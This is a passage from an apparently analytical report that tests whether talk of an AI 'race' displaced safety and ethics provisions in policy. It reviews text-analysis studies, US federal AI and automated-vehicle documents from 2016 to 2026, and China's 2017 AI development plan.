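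Geopolitics appears in 37 documents, so only one has it without both of the other frames. Ethics appears in 57 documents, and the two groups above account for 55 of them, which leaves two. The odd geopolitics document may or may not be one of those two. This gives two possible results:

| | 37 documents with geopolitics | 26 documents without |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics present, if the odd document lacks ethics | 36 (97%) | 21 (81%) |
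| Ethics present, if the odd document has ethics | 37 (100%) | 20 (77%) |

In both cases, ethics is more common where geopolitics is present. Only six of the 63 documents lack the ethics frame, and five or all six of them also lack geopolitics. If the six were distributed at random, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding one or none among the 37 documents with geopolitics. This is evidence against simple omission, which predicts the opposite pattern, but it is modest because recoding two or three documents would change the result.

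Document length alone could produce the same result, even if the frames were unconnected. Suppose that every paragraph in a collection has a 5% chance of mentioning ethics and, independently, a 2% chance of mentioning geopolitics. A ten-paragraph memo then has a 40% chance of mentioning ethics and an 18% chance of mentioning geopolitics, while a hundred-paragraph report has chances of 99% and 87%. If half the collection were memos and half were reports, ethics would appear in 89% of the documents that mention geopolitics and 48% of those that don't, because most of the documents that mention geopolitics would be reports, and nearly all reports would mention ethics.

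Schiff gave every document equal weight in his rankings of problems and solutions so that a long report on bias would not dominate them. That correction does not help with counts of whether a document mentions a topic at all. A fair comparison would use documents of similar length and type, or compare the number of ethics paragraphs per hundred.

Officials decided which documents to list on AI.gov, and an office that wanted to present American policy as trustworthy had a reason to list ones that mention ethics. Many of the 63 documents also respond to the same executive orders and so are not independent decisions. Geopolitics dominates only four of them, so if race language does harm only when it takes over a document, there are too few cases to tell.

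The result is not evidence against the view that drafters subordinated ethics and safety to competition. A document that promises safety tests and then allows waivers for competitive reasons contains both frames, so it would count in the table as ethics surviving alongside geopolitics. The overlap could be 100% even in a collection where drafters had subordinated every safety rule to competition.

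### Members of Congress on Twitter

The document counts are a poor guide to change over time because Schiff combined all five years. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tracked the same three themes in social media posts by politicians and the public from January 2017 to December 2019, with *New York Times* articles for comparison. He calls the third theme the competition frame in this paper. A computer assigned a frame to any text containing at least one word from that frame's list.

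| Source | Items about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 413 (28%) | 417 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| Tweets by the public | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The *Times* scores high partly because its articles are long, as memos and reports are. A thousand-word article has many more chances than a tweet to include "advantage", "China" or "weapon", all of which count towards competition. CSET's stricter keyword rule gave a rate of about 3% for the newspaper over a longer period. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the true share of race language in the *Times*.

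The ethics list includes every word that begins with "safe", along with "trust", "threat", "fear" and "democracy". It therefore cannot be used to count safety separately, and a tweet about keeping Americans safe from a Chinese threat would count as both ethics and competition. Such mistakes seem to be rare. When Schiff classified 1,000 congressional tweets by hand, 98% of those the computer had labelled as competition were labelled correctly, although the computer missed about a fifth of the competition tweets he found.

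The competition frame rose from almost none of Congress members' AI tweets in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019, while the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half and overtook innovation. Members evidently kept talking about ethics as they talked more about China. Most tweets contain only one frame, so they did this mainly in separate tweets. But a member can tweet about both without having to choose between them, as the drafter of a budget must.

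Schiff also tested which groups influenced which, using two standard time-series methods. The simpler one, ARIMA, accounts for how each series depends on its own past, then checks whether an unusually busy week for one group goes with an unusually busy week for another. When the public's tweets about AI rose one standard deviation above their usual level, members of Congress tweeted about 22% more. The figure was 20% for tweets about innovation and about 4% for competition, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The competition result was also indistinguishable from zero when the *Times* replaced the public in the analysis. The second method, which follows all three groups at once and allows for delays of up to two weeks, gave similar results.

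Schiff found no sign that members of Congress took up competition because the public or the *Times* did, and suggests that they may have turned to military and foreign-policy experts instead. That would fit CSET's finding that the Senate and the Defense Department were among the main American users of race language to urge action. But the test was weak, because it looked for weekly changes and Congress averaged less than one competition tweet a week by his baseline. The results also concern legislators, while the executive branch wrote most of the American documents.

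### Counts across countries

Cross-country counts cover governments with different ambitions and traditions, but the existing ones mostly leave out race language. Researchers who coded 31 national strategies published between 2017 and 2021 found thirteen functions that governments set for themselves. Ethics and regulation each appear in 24 strategies and national security in eight. Rivalry with other countries is not one of the thirteen. The researchers counted removing legal obstacles to innovation as support for the private sector, separate from making rules for AI, so promises to deregulate do not inflate the figure for regulation.

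The same researchers then fitted a topic model with three groups of words, because a larger number was hard to interpret. After inspecting the words, they named the groups "control", "development" and "promotion". Control, which covers rules, ethics and data, made up 39% of all the text. Development, which covers the state's own projects and research, made up 32%, and promotion, which covers helping companies and training people, made up 28%.

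The results for individual countries only partly fit displacement. Development takes up more than 70% of the Russian and South Korean strategies, and close readers found some of the bluntest competition passages and calls for deregulation in those countries' documents. But development also exceeds 70% in Japan's strategy, and a long tradition of state-led industrial policy would produce the same vocabulary even without a race. Germany's strategy is more than 70% control, although Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" to win customers around the world. The researchers also counted national security as part of control in their hand coding, so a government that added a chapter on military threats could come out as more concerned with control.

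Counting how often a country names its rivals can be a misleading measure of competition, as a separate comparison of American and Chinese texts shows. A 2016 American report on AI and the economy mentions China three times, while the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI mentions it 205 times. Among the Chinese national documents, only a paper on standards mentions the United States, eight times and usually alongside the EU or Japan. China's 2017 plan nevertheless aimed for world leadership by 2030.

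That comparison also offers some evidence of displacement. The American executive order of February 2019 has significantly more rhetoric about leadership and significantly fewer ethical terms than two congressional documents from the same presidency, the reverse of the pattern in Schiff's 63 documents. But this evidence rests on three texts, and an executive order that directs agencies would differ from a congressional document in any case.

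The broadest and most recent comparison is *How countries write their AI futures*, an article by Antoine and Chalmers for LSE Business Review. In 2026 they scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. From these scores they built two measures and sorted the countries into four clusters. They wanted to test the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models, and found that none of the three anchors its own group. The United States shares a cluster with Denmark, Bangladesh and Brazil, and China shares one with India, Japan and Estonia.

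The eight themes include neither race language nor safety. The closest measure is "governance orientation", the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. This measure is poorly suited to studying displacement because a government's score moves away from regulation whether it deletes its rules or keeps them all and adds text about growth.

The choice of edition also matters. Antoine and Chalmers used the American plan of July 2025 and point out that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere on their map. Their results are therefore not evidence about 2016 to 2020, but they show how unstable such classifications are when set beside the topic model:

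| Country | Main topic in the model of 31 strategies (over 70% of the text) | Cluster in Antoine and Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, New Zealand | Control | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |
| Denmark, Sweden | Control | Growth-oriented (climate and data) |
| Estonia | Control | Balanced (economic and public) |
| Japan | Development | Balanced (economic and public) |
| South Korea | Development | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |

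Only Germany, New Zealand and Japan fall roughly where one would expect from the topic model. Some of the other differences may be real policy changes between editions, and some must come from the methods. Someone who wanted to prove that competitive countries neglect regulation could choose whichever classification supported that claim.

Two smaller projects are evidence against a simple link between leading in AI and lacking rules. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated the strategies of 34 countries as high, medium or low on six attributes, one of which covers concerns such as bias and transparency in algorithms. The United States rated high on all six and Canada low on all six, though Canada's result probably reflects the narrow aims of its 2017 strategy. Researchers at George Mason University ran a topic model on policy documents from many governments and found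 that the countries ahead in AI, including the United States and China, had more differentiated regulatory agencies. Wealth and administrative capacity could explain both findings.

### A design that could test displacement

None of the studies reviewed here measures race language against safety provisions across many countries and over time. Schiff's document study codes paragraphs for both geopolitics and risk assessment, but only for one government. His study of tweets covers change over time but not provisions. The counts of national strategies cover many countries but don't measure race language. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, compared policy instruments from 22 countries and the EU and found considerable variation in how governments approach governing AI. Race language might help explain that variation,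 but so might many other things.

The dissertation *No Fate But What We Make* is the closest in design. It uses computational text analysis to compare American, European and Chinese approaches to governing AI from 2016 to 2024. Three jurisdictions are too few to separate the effect of race language from their other differences, and rivalry is also most real among these three.

A better design would start with every published version of each country's strategy, including consultation drafts, in the original language, and add companion documents such as ethics guidelines and sector rules. One team would then code race language, counting competition between countries but not between companies, and record forewords separately from chapters.

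A second team would code provisions from copies with the race passages blacked out. It would not count statements of good intent, and it would separate provisions that protect customers from those that protect people outside the sale, since competition may well displace only the second kind. To detect subordination, it would record each provision's stated purpose and any waiver. To detect non-delivery, researchers would return two years later and check whether the safety provisions had been carried out as often as the others.

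The analysis would compare changes within countries. Suppose that six governments use much more race language in their second version than in their first, and that their average number of safety provisions rises from three to four, while the average rises from three to six among governments whose race language did not change, because ethics guidelines and international principles accumulated in the meantime. The first six would then average two provisions fewer than expected, although their own increase, looked at alone, seems to show that race language does no harm. This shortfall would not appear in Schiff's totals, since every document would still include ethics.

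Coding hundreds of texts by hand in dozens of languages would be expensive, and language models could do much of it. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted this approach in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, sorting more than 950 governance documents by the risks and mitigations they cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which presents the results in its *AI Governance Map*, warns that most of the documents are American and that the models tend to count a document as covering a subject when it merely contains governance-related language. That error is especially harmful to a test of displacement, because a strategy full of vague promises would appear to contain many safety provisions, and the count would not show the loss of concrete ones. Human coders would have to check a large sample, with two of them reading each text.

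Even this design would leave some doubt about cause, since a government may adopt race language in the same year that it changes ministers or cuts its budget. Researchers could reduce the doubt by comparing safety provisions with other provisions that the same events should have affected. Few countries had published two versions of a strategy by the end of 2020, so the test would also have to include later editions, which cover much more capable systems.

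## United States policy documents from 2016 to 2020

Schiff's counts combine five years of American documents into one total, so they do not show what happened to any single provision. The federal government revised or replaced several of its AI texts in those years, which allows a comparison of documents on the same subject from before and after talk of leadership and rivals became common in Washington. It updated its 2016 research plan in 2019, replaced its policy on automated vehicles after a year, and issued its guidance on regulating AI first as a draft and then in final form. But Donald Trump became president in January 2017, three months after the first reports. A provision that disappeared later may have been removed because of race language, the new administration's wider campaign against regulation, or lobbying.

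### Two reports from the Obama White House

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, issued both reports of October 2016. The policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contains very little race language. It calls the United States "a leader in AI R&D" that could help to coordinate research worldwide, and recommends that the government monitor progress in other countries. It uses the verb "race" for machines that might one day "race far ahead of humans in intelligence". Its most competitive sentence is about President Obama's proposal to spend $3.9 billion on automated and connected vehicles, partly so that the country "maintains its lead".

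The administration was already reluctant to regulate AI as such. It had asked for public comments and received 161, and commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. It proposed that agencies start from their existing rules, count the risks AI removes as well as those it adds, and look for ways to lower the cost of any new rule "without adversely impacting safety or market fairness". It did not cite a foreign competitor to justify any of this.

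*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) states that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if its developers cannot reach justified confidence in its safety. To illustrate the difficulty, it describes a photo-captioning program that was accurate on a high percentage of all photos but labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued at a preparatory workshop that developers should list the bad outcomes they could imagine and write specialised tests to rule out each one.

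The 23 recommendations do little to put this principle into practice. They call for federal agencies to verify the AI they use for decisions about individuals, and to review grant terms so that states and cities buy systems with evidence of efficacy and fairness. They also call for professional societies to help build a field of AI safety engineering. For private products, they rely on existing regulators, such as those for cars and aircraft. The only recommendation with a deadline is for a further report on jobs.

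The second report, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), covers federally funded research, and its language is slightly more competitive. The plan notes that the United States no longer led the world in the number of journal articles on deep learning, even counting only cited articles. It also predicts that the nations strongest in AI research will become "the frontrunners" in developing and selling AI. It uses the first point to show how global the field had become and the second to argue for studying the research workforce, but it uses neither to argue for skipping a precaution.

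Safety is one of the plan's seven strategies. The drafters gave four reasons why AI is hard to make safe:

- Nobody can exhaustively test a system in a complex environment.
- A system that goes on learning after deployment may behave unpredictably.
- Programmers may specify the wrong goal.
- People respond to the same system in different ways.

The 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan called for research on software that might one day rewrite itself, including ways to confine such a system during evaluation. It also called for standards in ten areas, including safety, and suggested that agencies write AI standards into their purchasing requirements, which would have given the standards some force without a new law. But the plan left research agendas and budgets to the individual agencies.

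### The industry summit and the 2019 executive order

The Trump administration held its first large public event on AI in May 2018, the White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence for American Industry. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), more than 100 officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders discussed the policies needed to realise AI's promise and maintain American leadership. The main themes in the official summary were research, workers, barriers to innovation and uses in particular industries, and did not include safety.

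The summary also made the handicap argument, that overly burdensome regulation moves innovation overseas rather than stopping it. This is the earliest clear case in this series of officials citing foreign competition as a reason to regulate less. But the argument was against rules in general, and no AI testing rule was under discussion that it could have blocked.

Race language reached the title of a presidential document in February 2019, when Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, give researchers more access to federal data and computing power, and train workers. It also aimed to protect American technology from rivals. It mentions safety mainly in the context of speeding up adoption, as in its principle of reducing barriers to the safe testing and deployment of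 AI.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to write a plan for federal work on technical standards. It gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, the same time to issue guidance on regulating AI. NIST published its plan on time, in August 2019. The budget office released a draft in January 2020 and the final guidance that November, fifteen months late. If race language had led officials to neglect safety work and hurry deregulation, we would expect the standards plan to have been late and the regulatory guidance on time.

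### What changed in the research plan

The 2019 plan is the best place to look for omissions because it directly revises the 2016 text. A request for public comment on whether to change the seven strategies drew nearly 50 responses, none of which called for removing any. The plan reprints the original wording of all seven with minor edits and puts new material in shaded boxes at the top of each chapter. The passage on software that rewrites itself is unchanged, including the call for research on confining it.

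The new material on safety asks for more than the old. It calls for methods to keep the creation, evaluation, deployment and containment of AI safe as systems become more capable, and for new benchmarks to test their safety. By then the research agencies of the Defense Department and the intelligence services had started programmes against specific attacks, such as corrupting training data. The same edition also used more race language. The cover letter promised that the plan would help the country "continue to lead the world", and the introduction added a need to protect American research from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

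In the 2016 executive summary, the safety strategy began by stating that, before AI systems are in widespread use, "assurance is needed" that they will operate safely. The 2019 summary replaced this with an instruction to "advance knowledge of how to design" safe and reliable systems. The full 2019 chapter keeps the requirement for assurance, though the summary alone suggests that a precondition for deployment had become a research topic. The 2019 summary also reduced the ethics and standards strategies to short instructions. Editing for brevity therefore explains the change better than rivalry does.

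The absence of regulation from the 2019 plan also has limited significance. The plan "by design" makes no recommendations on governing or deploying AI, but the 2016 plan did not set policy on the use of AI either. In 2016 a companion report covered regulation, whereas in 2019 the budget office had not yet produced its guidance. For most of a year and a half after the executive order, the administration had a detailed position on research but at most a draft on regulation.

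The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, calls research and development a top priority for "maintaining global leadership in AI". Research agencies generally used race language this way, as a reason to fund them. The argument supports funding safety research as much as any other kind, provided that safety work is counted as research.

### NIST's plan for standards

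NIST's August 2019 plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, identified nine areas in which AI needed standards, including safety, risk management, performance testing methods, and trustworthiness. It also recommended research on how to measure trustworthiness, because a standard is of little use unless people can tell whether a product meets it.

Leadership here meant influence over the standards that other countries would adopt. This race to write the rules gave NIST a competitive reason to work on testing. The standards were to be voluntary, with industry taking the lead. That approach predated the Trump administration and its dislike of regulation. The 2016 policy report had already described the American approach as "industry-led; voluntary; consensus-driven" and based it on existing law. NIST therefore did not weaken a binding scheme or propose one.

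### The Defense Department and the security commission

Military documents have the strongest race language and some of the firmest commitments on testing. The Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy, published in summary in February 2019, warned that heavy Chinese and Russian investment in military AI could erode American advantages. One of its five lines of action was "leading in military ethics and AI safety", which included research on more reliable systems and new ways to test them.

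A year later, in February 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system must have well-defined uses and be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. A governable one must allow people to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. When Mark Esper, the defence secretary, announced the principles, he called for faster adoption of AI to keep the country's strategic position.

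The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, proposed an earlier version of the principles in October 2019. The board wanted the department to take steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people. The department's version promises to "minimize" unintended bias, which is weaker, though engineers could reasonably object that nobody can avoid bias completely. The department kept the requirement to test.

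The department also had an older and stricter provision, Directive 3000.09. Since 2012 it has required rigorous testing of weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The 2016 policy report described this procedure with approval. The Trump administration left the directive in place through four years of rising rivalry with China, and the Biden administration updated it in January 2023.

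Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chair. Its interim report of November 2019 warned that America's role as the world's leading innovator was under threat and treated the adoption of AI as urgent. It also said that ethics and strategic necessity were compatible. In 2020 the commission sent Congress and the president recommendations on research funding, recruitment, microchips and export controls. In July it added practices for agencies to use in documenting how engineers built a system, testing its performance and monitoring it after deployment.

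The commission supported testing mainly because commanders and operators would not use systems they did not trust, a reason it explained more fully in its final report of March 2021. This treated safety as a means of competing, but it did not weaken the tests, since a commander gains nothing from a test that passes faulty equipment. Because the commission's remit was national security, its proposals on testing would have done little for civilians such as patients and pedestrians.

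### The budget office's guidance on regulation

The budget office's memorandum of November 2020 is the only document in the series wholly about regulation. It covers AI developed and used outside the government. The office told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and, before writing a rule, to consider alternatives such as guidance for a single sector, pilot programmes or voluntary standards. It also warned against holding AI to a standard so high that society would lose its benefits.

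The memorandum has ten principles for agencies to follow, including risk assessment, fairness, transparency, and safety and security. All ten were in the January draft and remained after the consultation.

The document comes closest to a race argument in its principle on flexibility. There the office called targeted conformity assessment (checks that a product meets set requirements) essential. In the next sentence, it asked agencies to keep in mind how other countries use AI and to ensure that American rules did not put American companies at a disadvantage. An agency could cite that sentence as a reason to soften a test. No other passage in the civilian documents comes as near to subordinating testing to competition.

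Yet most of the memorandum's reasoning is about costs and benefits, and much of it repeats the 2016 policy report. Both documents ask agencies to look at existing rules first and to weigh the risks AI reduces against those it creates. They differ on the burden of proof. The 2016 report favored cheaper rules where these would be equally safe, whereas the 2020 memorandum begins by requiring agencies to justify having a rule at all.

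Agencies had until May 2021, when Joe Biden was president, to submit plans for applying the guidance, and most never published one. Lack of follow-through therefore affected this deregulatory document as much as any safety provision.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Race language | Safety research, testing and standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy report, October 2016 | Sparse; the country is "a leader" that helps to coordinate research | Agencies should verify the AI they use; a new field of safety engineering; voluntary standards | Adapt existing rules; no broad regulation of AI |
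| Research plan, October 2016 | Some, on the workforce and long-term research | Two of seven strategies, on safety and on standards | Outside its scope |
| White House summit, May 2018 | Leadership; burdensome rules send innovation overseas | Not a main theme | Remove barriers |
| Executive Order 13859, February 2019 | In the title; protect technology from rivals | NIST to plan for standards within 180 days | Budget office to write guidance within 180 days |
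| Defense Department strategy, 2018 (published February 2019) | Names China and Russia | Safety and ethics among five lines of action; new testing methods | Covers the department only |
| Research plan, June 2019 | Stronger than in 2016 | Keeps the 2016 text; adds benchmarks and containment | Outside its scope |
| NIST plan, August 2019 | In the title | Nine areas for standards; research on measuring trustworthiness | Voluntary standards only |
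| Defense Department principles, February 2020 | In the announcement | Testing throughout a system's life; ability to switch it off | Covers the department only |
| Security commission, 2019–2020 | Strong throughout | Testing and monitoring practices for agencies | Mainly export controls and protection of technology |
| Budget office memorandum, November 2020 | Mild; avoid putting American companies at a disadvantage | Safety among ten principles; conformity checks; voluntary standards | Avoid rules that needlessly hamper innovation |

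Race language increases down the table, and so, on the whole, do commitments to safety research and testing. Binding duties on private companies are missing throughout, including in the two rows before the change of president. The exceptions are in sectors that already had regulators, so the history of automated vehicles is better evidence about displacement than any general strategy.

### Automated vehicles: the 2016 policy and its replacement

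American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, does not approve cars before sale, but it can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. Its standards were written for cars with human drivers and do not include a driving test for software.

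The National Science and Technology Council explained in 2016 why self-driving software is hard to test. Human driving in the United States results in about one death per 100 million miles travelled, so a system must handle many rare situations correctly to be as safe. Commercial airlines share data on incidents, including near misses, but carmakers had no comparable arrangement, and national reporting was consistent only for fatal accidents. Without that data, developers need to drive many more miles to show that their system is safe.

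In September 2016 the Department of Transportation released its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The policy had four parts: a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers, a model policy for states, a review of NHTSA's existing powers, and a discussion of new powers it might seek. In September 2017 Elaine Chao, Trump's transportation secretary, replaced it with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, which reduced the safety assessment to 12 points and omitted the discussion of new powers.

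| In the 2016 policy | Status in 2016 | In the 2017 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven safety elements: system safety, conditions in which the car can drive itself, detection of objects and events, fallback after a failure, validation methods, human–machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, consumer education, compliance with traffic laws | Voluntary | Kept, still voluntary |
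| Data recording and sharing | Voluntary | Recording kept; wider sharing dropped |
| Privacy; registration and certification; ethical considerations | Voluntary | Dropped from the assessment |
| Safety assessment letter to NHTSA | Requested; NHTSA might later make it compulsory | Voluntary self-assessment, with no duty to submit it |
| Letter four months before road tests of a new automated feature | Requested | Dropped; no need to delay testing |
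| Government approval before sale, or proof of safety to NHTSA before sale | Possible new powers | Dropped |
| Orders to stop using a dangerous vehicle immediately | Possible new power | Dropped |
| Control over software changes after sale | Possible new power | Dropped |
| More exemptions from existing standards | Possible new power | Dropped, but taken up in Congress |
| Recall of unsafe vehicles | In force | In force |

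The safety assessment was already voluntary in 2016, but the 2017 guidance removed the prospect that it would become compulsory. In 2016, a manufacturer had reason to expect that NHTSA would read its letter, might turn the request into a rule and might ask Congress for the power to refuse approval. A year later, a manufacturer could publish a brochure about its safety work or publish nothing.

The elements that remained deal mostly with crashes, while those removed are largely ethical questions or matters for other authorities, such as privacy, which belongs chiefly to the Federal Trade Commission. Wider data sharing is an exception. It was a safety measure that the 2016 policy report had specifically recommended expanding, and its removal is the clearest weakening of a safety provision in the list.

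Few companies took part in the voluntary system. By May 2019, according to the National Science and Technology Council, fourteen had released self-assessments, while about sixty held permits to test automated cars in California alone. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, recommended in November 2019 that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate those it received. NHTSA did not do so, but in June 2021, under Biden, it ordered companies to report crashes, which restored some of the data that the 2017 guidance had stopped asking them to share.

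### Weighing the rival causes

Race language is a weak explanation for the changes of 2017. Chao said in February of that year that she was reviewing the Obama policy, five months before China published its AI plan. Her department justified the new guidance mainly as a way to save lives, improve mobility and remove unnecessary barriers to innovation. The phrase "American leadership" first appeared in the title of the department's vehicle guidance in the fourth edition, in January 2020, long after the 2016 proposals were gone.

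The general drive to cut regulation fits the dates much better. Ten days after his inauguration, Trump ordered agencies across the government to identify two rules for repeal for every new one they issued. In 2020, his administration also relaxed fuel-economy standards for ordinary cars, which had no connection to an AI race. An administration that loosens rules across the board will loosen AI rules too, whatever its officials say about China.

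Lobbying probably shaped the details. Carmakers opposed government approval before sale, and the four-month notice was a burden on companies that wanted to put new features on the road. Both disappeared, while the elements that companies could satisfy by describing work they were already doing stayed in. Congress was also listening to the industry, but the SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in September 2017, would have made safety assessments compulsory while raising the annual limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 100,000 per manufacturer. The bill stalled in the Senate.

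Drones are a useful comparison because the president, the department and the technology were much the same. Aviation law generally requires permission to fly, whereas car law lets manufacturers sell first and answer for defects later. In August 2016 a new rule allowed commercial flights of small drones under strict conditions, including daylight, a licensed operator and a 400-foot height limit. The Federal Aviation Administration intended to relax the conditions as evidence of safety built up, and in December 2020 the Trump administration allowed some flights at night and over people. It also required drones to broadcast their identity and location. Companies wanted these rules because without them the flights were illegal. If car law had worked the same way, manufacturers might well have lobbied for a federal test instead of against one.

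This suggests why some provisions survived. Agencies and universities wanted the money for safety research, and the research imposed no requirements on anyone. Voluntary standards suited industry and gave NIST a larger role. The armed forces kept their tests because equipment failures would harm them. The proposals that disappeared either needed a new law or would have taken up companies' time. The people they would have protected, such as pedestrians, had no comparable organisation behind them in 2017.

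The texts show that few binding safety provisions existed, so the race cannot have been used to justify removing many. They are much less informative about rules that agencies had not yet written. Both the summit's warning about innovation moving overseas and the budget office's sentence about disadvantaged companies were aimed at those future rules.

### From the 2020 law to "Winning the Race"

Congress wrote a national AI programme into law in January 2021, as part of the annual defence bill, and told NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it in January 2023. In May 2023 the Biden administration revised the research plan again. The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still gives priority to safety and puts more emphasis on international collaboration.

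In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that created the first federal duty to report on safety tests of the most powerful AI models. He based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry, so the duty itself rested on national security grounds. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The revocation is a better candidate for displacement than anything in 2017, because it removed a real obligation and Trump justified his AI policy in terms of American dominance. However, he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders at the same time, most of them unrelated to AI.

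By then officials were openly using the race as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In April, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, eased the crash-reporting order for automated vehicles and said that "we're in a race with China to out-innovate". This is direct evidence of a government loosening a specific safety provision and giving the race as a reason, and such evidence is missing for the vehicle changes of 2017. OpenAI and Google made similar arguments about competition in their advice on the coming AI plan.

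*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* appeared in July 2025. Its introduction compares the contest over AI to the space race. The plan calls for removing federal rules that hinder AI and for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It also includes safety provisions that the 2016 reports lacked, such as investment in research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, government evaluation of the most advanced models for national security risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, to make biological weapons harder to build. These provisions address security threats. The plan gives far less attention to harms such as discrimination, which had a whole section in the 2016 policy report.

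The dispute in 2026 was largely about state regulation of AI. Congress had not enacted the ten-year ban on state AI rules, and several states, including California, had passed AI safety laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order in which he described the country as in a race with its adversaries and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that obstructed national AI policy. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House published its legislative recommendations in March 2026. By late 2026, Congress had not passed a general law requiring companies to test AI models for safety before release.

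## China and the European Union: competition alongside regulation

By the end of 2020, the United States had plenty of race language but almost no new binding duties on AI companies outside sectors that already had a regulator. China and the European Union wrote about competition in much the same way in their first AI documents, yet both later passed binding rules. Race language therefore does not reliably prevent regulation. But a rule proposed in a strategy can still be delayed, weakened or given a different purpose, so the drafts and deadlines are as informative as the final laws.

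### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. The standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's opening section calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that developed countries are trying to seize the initiative in technology, talent, and "standards and regulations". It acknowledges that China lags in core algorithms, high-end chips and basic theory, and says the country urgently needs better infrastructure, regulations and standards. The plan thus treats writing rules as part of the competition, and weak regulation as one of the ways in which China is behind.

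The drafters set their targets in three steps, each of which includes law or ethics as well as industry.

| Deadline | China's position in the world | Size of the core AI industry | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | First technical standards; ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | More than 400 billion yuan | First set of AI laws and regulations; ability to assess and control the security of AI |
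| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

Only the industrial targets have numbers. Statistics can show whether the industry reached its target size in 2020, but the goal of having "initially" established norms in some areas is so vague that a government could hardly miss it. Chinese AI was supposed to match the world's best by 2020, five years before the country was due to have even a first set of AI laws. The drafters evidently planned to develop AI first and legislate later, so any delay in China's rules should be measured from 2025.

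The fifth part of the plan sets out the rules, beginning with a heading on laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI". The drafters wanted safety laws for driverless cars and service robots quickly so that these products could be put into use rapidly. Safety serves growth here, as in subordination, but the plan does not weaken the safety measures for that reason. The measures include research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing who is responsible for a failure, supervision of algorithms from design to use, tougher action against the abuse of data, and a test platform for certifying the security of AI products. The Obama White House reports did not go as far on private products. However, the plan puts a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying it out, and that ministry handles research rather than product regulation.

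The word "safety" in the English text translates *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, and some of the plan's provisions concern national security, secrecy and social stability. The drafters also look forward to AI that can grasp "group cognition and psychological changes" so that officials can react early. A researcher who counted safety provisions in translation would therefore include some that protect the state along with those that protect patients.

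### From the action plan to the governance principles

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan to carry out the first step. Most of the text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is a list of products with performance targets for 2020. The targets included Chinese–English translation that was more than 85% accurate and face recognition that correctly identified people more than 90% of the time in complex moving scenes.

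A few of these targets relate to safety. The best Chinese systems for reading medical images were to detect more than 95% of common diseases of organs such as the brain, lungs and heart, with fewer than 1% false negatives and fewer than 5% false positives. The first two figures are inconsistent under the usual definitions, because a program that misses fewer than 1% of cases detects more than 99% of them. The ministry also did not specify which scanners or patients a test should cover. A hospital could not have used these figures to decide whether to buy a product.

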